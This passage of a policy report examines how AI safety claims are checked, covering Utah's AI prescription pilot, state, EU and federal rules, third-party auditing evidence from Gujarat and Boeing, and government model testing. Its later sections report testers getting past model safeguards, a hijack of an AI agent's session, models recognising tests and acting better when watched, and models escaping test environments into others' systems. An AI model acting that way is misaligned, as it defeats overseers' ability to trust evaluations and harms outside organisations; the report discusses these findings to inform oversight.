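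The office's FAQ describes the stages somewhat differently from Bruce. Two doctors approve each early prescription, and monthly audits later cover at least 10 per cent of cases. To leave the first stage, a company must show at least 95 per cent agreement between the AI and the doctors, and no failures of the rules that block unsuitable patients. Doctronic's renewals would miss the 95 per cent threshold using the first doctors' figure of 91 per cent but meet it using the 97 per cent figure, so a regulatory agreement needs to specify how to count disagreements as well as the pass mark.

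### Endorsement, or a test after approval

A critic could fairly describe the Doctronic pilot as endorsement without verification. The state relied on a company that had studied a different task, called the service safe in a news release, and told the medical board afterwards. Doctronic also wrote the testing plan attached to the agreement. The plan lists measures such as how often the AI agrees with doctors, but sets no minimum score for any of them.

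On a more generous reading, Utah approved a test. The law had to let the AI renew real prescriptions before anyone could find out how well it does so. As long as doctors approve every renewal, patients probably face little more risk than with other online refill services, some of which also work without full medical records. The office has also used what it learned to tighten the terms. Arizona, by contrast, required no application from Uber and had no way to learn from the company's tests before one killed somebody.

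The second reading fits the first phase better. In the second phase, prescriptions reach the pharmacy before a doctor has looked at them, so the evidence for moving to that phase matters more than the evidence for starting the first. If the office allows the move based only on the judgement of Doctronic's doctors, it will be relying on the vendor to assess its own product.

Doctronic employs or contracts the doctors who do the checking. Patients pay $4 a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, and Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. The office has started an independent review of Doctronic's data. It also promises in its FAQ that auditing firms and academic organisations will examine decision logs from the pilots with patients' identities removed, but does not specify who pays them. The office approves the outside evaluators who will vet new proposals, which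 is better than letting companies choose their own, as Celotex and SoundThinking did.

The state publishes the agreements, the drug lists and summaries of the results, and the office reports to the legislature every year. Doctronic must also send the office redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases each month. Outside doctors would need those excerpts, or something like them, to judge whether the company's reviewers were right to approve 91 per cent of the AI's renewals. They may need similar records from other companies too. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that the state added three pilots in October, and the office's slides for the medical board include a request for help evaluating about 40 more proposals.

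## Safety claims by frontier AI developers in law and government agreements

Utah's AI office sees a sample of Doctronic's cases every month, but no state has a comparable view of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Current laws on frontier AI developers mostly require them to write their own safety rules, test their own models and publish a summary. Officials can punish a false statement, but they seldom see the test results that would reveal one. Governments and companies now favour outside auditors as the remedy, usually hired by the developer.

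### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Each of these developers must publish and follow its own framework for assessing and limiting "catastrophic risk", roughly a material risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

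The law sets no minimum safety level for models. It also lets developers decide whether to use outside testers. They must disclose how far third parties were involved, but may lawfully report that none were. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

Developers may black out trade secrets and details that could endanger the public if they keep the full version for five years. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The office has no general power to demand the tests behind these summaries. The attorney general could seek them in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one, probably from an employee. The law protects staff who report a serious danger.

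SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue.

In an early dispute under SB 53, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework promised extra safeguards at that level against misbehavior by the model itself. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. SB 53's publication rules made it easier for outsiders to compare OpenAI's conduct with its commitments, but OpenAI had written those commitments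 itself, and vague wording makes a violation harder to establish.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is now similar to California's law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will publish yearly reports on them.

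Of the three states' measures, only Illinois's SB 315 (2026) would require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The governor had not yet signed the bill when the firm wrote in June.

### The European Union's two routes

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from particular uses of AI. It requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, test their models and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

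Under that chapter, a developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a full safety report by the time it puts a model on the market. It also has to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed or it can't find anyone qualified. The developer publishes a summary of the report only if doing so would help to assess or reduce the risk.

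The AI Office can obtain much more information than California's officials. It can demand documents, test a model itself, appoint independent experts and request access to source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading answers. However, the developer still writes the report, and the office has to decide when to check its claims.

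For specific "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, the EU AI Act mostly relies on self-assessment. The vendor signs a declaration that its product complies and attaches the CE mark. An outside body must check some biometric systems, but not recruitment software. A vendor can also decide that a product on the high-risk list is not high-risk in practice, as long as it records its reasons and registers the product. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses.

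### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports.

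The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

In early December the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, by which date each company will also "aim to" have held a board committee meeting, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors will therefore start work a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check, which the companies will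 write themselves. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The arrangement closely resembles the system for checking American companies' accounts, with internal controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and a board committee. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees that system. But the accord has no equivalent of the public board that Congress created in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect auditors. Its announced terms also do not require companies to publish what the auditors find.

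| Instrument | What the public sees | Who tests | Who sees raw results | Maximum cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Framework and a summary for each model | Developer; outsiders optional | Developer | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York, from 2027 | Much the same | Developer; outsiders optional | Developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, largest models | Summaries, where useful | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; AI Office may test | AI Office, on request | 3 per cent of revenue or €15 million |
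| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | Register entry | Vendor | National authorities, on request | 1 per cent of revenue or €7.5 million |
| White House accord | Timetable for controls | Developer and the auditor it hires | Developer; auditor's access not fixed | None |

California's $1 million penalty for a single violation would hardly matter to a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, which takes in that much in about ten minutes. The European maximum for the same developer would be $1.5 billion. Companies also answer to investors and consumer regulators for false statements, as Evolv did over its weapons scanners, but usually only after somebody has shown that the statement was false.

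### Bills for stronger checks

Most of the model bills described earlier would loosen the rules on AI, but since the summer the proposals in Congress have become stricter. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have replaced the Californian, New York and Illinois measures with a federal version. The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As referred, the bill covered models above the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law and set fines of up to $10 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). It also limited state laws.

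Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the new version with two other proposals on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test | Release | Status in early December 2026 |
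|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | No binding federal safety standards; government may block a dangerous model | Revised by Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Government approval needed first | Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary may block release | Discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican |

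None of them is law, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and need reintroducing. Democrats will then control both houses, but their bills would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes in both houses to override his veto. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, a delay that Hashim and colleagues regard as the bill's biggest problem.

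The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act are private organisations that would compete to assess developers. Fathom, a group that campaigns for this model, welcomed the bill because it does not fix one testing method in law. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work "does not hold up in the field". That safeguard would be reasonable for products that fail often and do little harm each time. For rare catastrophes, a regulator would need a way to identify lenient verifiers earlier, because the failure in the field would be the event the verifier was supposed to prevent.

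California considered a similar scheme in 2025. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and, if they could choose the certifier, to pick a lenient one. The bill stalled in committee. Some of the state's lawmakers now want independent auditors stationed inside AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

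Schiff made the same case for the whole country in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026). He wanted "truly independent monitors" and thought a law was needed to require them at every company. A monitor who works on site has better access, but isn't independent if the company can remove them.

### What happened when companies hired their own auditors

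The best evidence on this comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required plants with high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose its auditor and negotiated and paid the fee, and the auditor measured the plant's emissions and reported to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them into a new system for two years, leaving 240 in the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

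- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurement.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random sample of the readings soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

The researchers also re-measured emissions at plants in the old system to check how honest the audit reports were. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants broke the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot from chimneys), but the re-checks put the true share at 59 per cent. At least 52 of every 100 plants were therefore over the limit despite having a report that cleared them. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

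Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time reported more honestly where the plant had not chosen them, so the problem was more the arrangement than the people in it. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and those that had polluted most made the largest cuts. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits.

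The trial introduced all its changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or re-checking had the most effect. A later experiment by the same four economists suggests that how checks are targeted matters. They doubled the rate of government inspections at some Gujarat plants, choosing the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's staff had been better at finding the worst polluters when they could decide where to go.

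Under the White House accord, as in the old Gujarat system, each company will hire its own auditor and nobody will re-check the results. AI auditors may well be more honest than Gujarat's were, because the public watches AI companies far more closely than it does any single dye works. But they will have fewer possible clients. An auditor that embarrasses one of six companies may lose a sixth of its market and its access to that company's next model.

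Aviation shows what can go wrong when the checkers work for the vendor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees carry out many certification checks on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, it delegated much of the review of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down after a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the safety analysis it gave the FAA still described the weaker version. MCAS played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of responding employees who did this work had perceived undue pressure. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. The crashes show that a regulator has to learn of changes made to a product after the first assessment. They are a poor argument against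 ever delegating checks, a practice that had supported a very good safety record for decades.

### What government testers have found

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute already test frontier models. Developers give them access by agreement, sometimes before a model's release and sometimes to versions without the usual safeguards.

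In November 2024, the American and British AI Safety Institutes, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute, published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers used publicly known methods to get past the safeguards they tested in most cases. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. An intruder who combined them with a known kind of attack could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. That December, the British institute reported that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, although this took its experts minutes for one model and hours for another released six months later.

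These results show that outsiders with good access find serious problems that a capable developer has missed, and that the developer is often glad to hear about them. The published results are also selective, because both sides influence what becomes public, and a developer who dislikes the findings can stop giving access.

An executive order in June 2026 set up a broader framework for early access, with the National Security Agency in a leading role (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026). The order asks developers to give the government about a month with a new model before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the government gained no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day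 Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The practice may have become stricter than the order's text. By December, Hashim and colleagues thought the MONITOR Act's compulsory approval would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

Funding limits how much the testers can do. CAISI's appropriation was $15 million a year, and the June draft bill would have authorised $100 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). If five leading developers each released a new model every two months, CAISI's entire current budget would come to $500,000 for each of the year's 30 models. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee voted in June to put the centre into law.

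OpenAI has proposed requiring CAISI to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that, under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI ran out of time. If a small budget kept CAISI from finishing an evaluation in time, the developer could release the model without it. The institute also questioned whether a new industry of private assessors was necessary, since a government team might be faster and more independent with only about five developers to assess.

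### Why models are harder to check than chimneys

Gujarat's auditors measured pollution from a fixed chimney in an agreed unit and compared it with a legal limit, whereas AI testers have no equally settled unit, limit or object to test.

A safety test result depends on how the tester counts. If a model gives a working answer to a dangerous question in 5 per cent of attempts, its developer could honestly publish that figure. But a person who asks ten times has about a 40 per cent chance of getting a working answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and one who asks 50 times has about a 92 per cent chance, if the attempts are independent. Readers of a test summary need to know how many attempts the testers allowed, which version they used and whether its safeguards were on. The raw results would show this, but the public and most officials do not get them.

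The product also changes after the test. A developer can retrain a model, loosen its safeguards, or connect it to tools that let it send emails and run programs. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counted the computing used in later "substantial modification" towards its threshold, which would catch major retraining. But new tools and instructions can change what a model is able to do without any retraining. Utah's staged review has a similar problem with prescriptions. Frontier developers update their products far more often than anyone could repeat a full set of tests.

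Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, a further difficulty that does not arise with fire tests or crash counts. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models about 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people.

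A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, and when the researchers altered that reasoning to remove the suspicion, covert actions became more frequent. Some of the improvement was therefore real, but some probably occurred because the model suspected a test, and the researchers could not fully separate the two.

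Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real cases, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in about 1 per cent of tests, and if they ran 100, they would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. If they saw none, the rule used earlier for acne prescriptions would suggest a true rate below 3 per cent. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model would recognise most of those too. Testers would need records of how people use the model, or ways to examine its internal workings, and they depend heavily on the developer for both.

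### The case for relying on developers

That dependence is the best argument for letting developers do most of the testing. They know how they trained a model and what earlier versions did, and they can watch it in use across millions of conversations. They have also disclosed serious problems, some of which officials would probably have struggled to discover by themselves. According to Mascellino, before the accord Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents.

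Outside review can also delay the benefits of a useful model, including to people who defend computer systems, and a review that takes six months may assess a version that nobody uses any more. A developer can start testing while a model is still in training, months before an outside body sees it. This is a reason to involve outside bodies earlier, as the SAFE AI Act would do by testing models before a company uses them internally.

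The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was for Tesla's mileage records. A full account of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen could help someone else do the same, and each additional laboratory with access to an unreleased model is another place it could be stolen from. Publishing raw results is therefore sometimes a bad idea, but showing them in confidence to a few government staff with security clearance is much less risky, and developers already do this when they choose to.

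The cost argument is the same as for pesticides, since developers pay for their own tests. But a government team could re-run only a few of the tests in each developer's report, chosen at random as in Gujarat, if the developer had to hand over the model and the original results.
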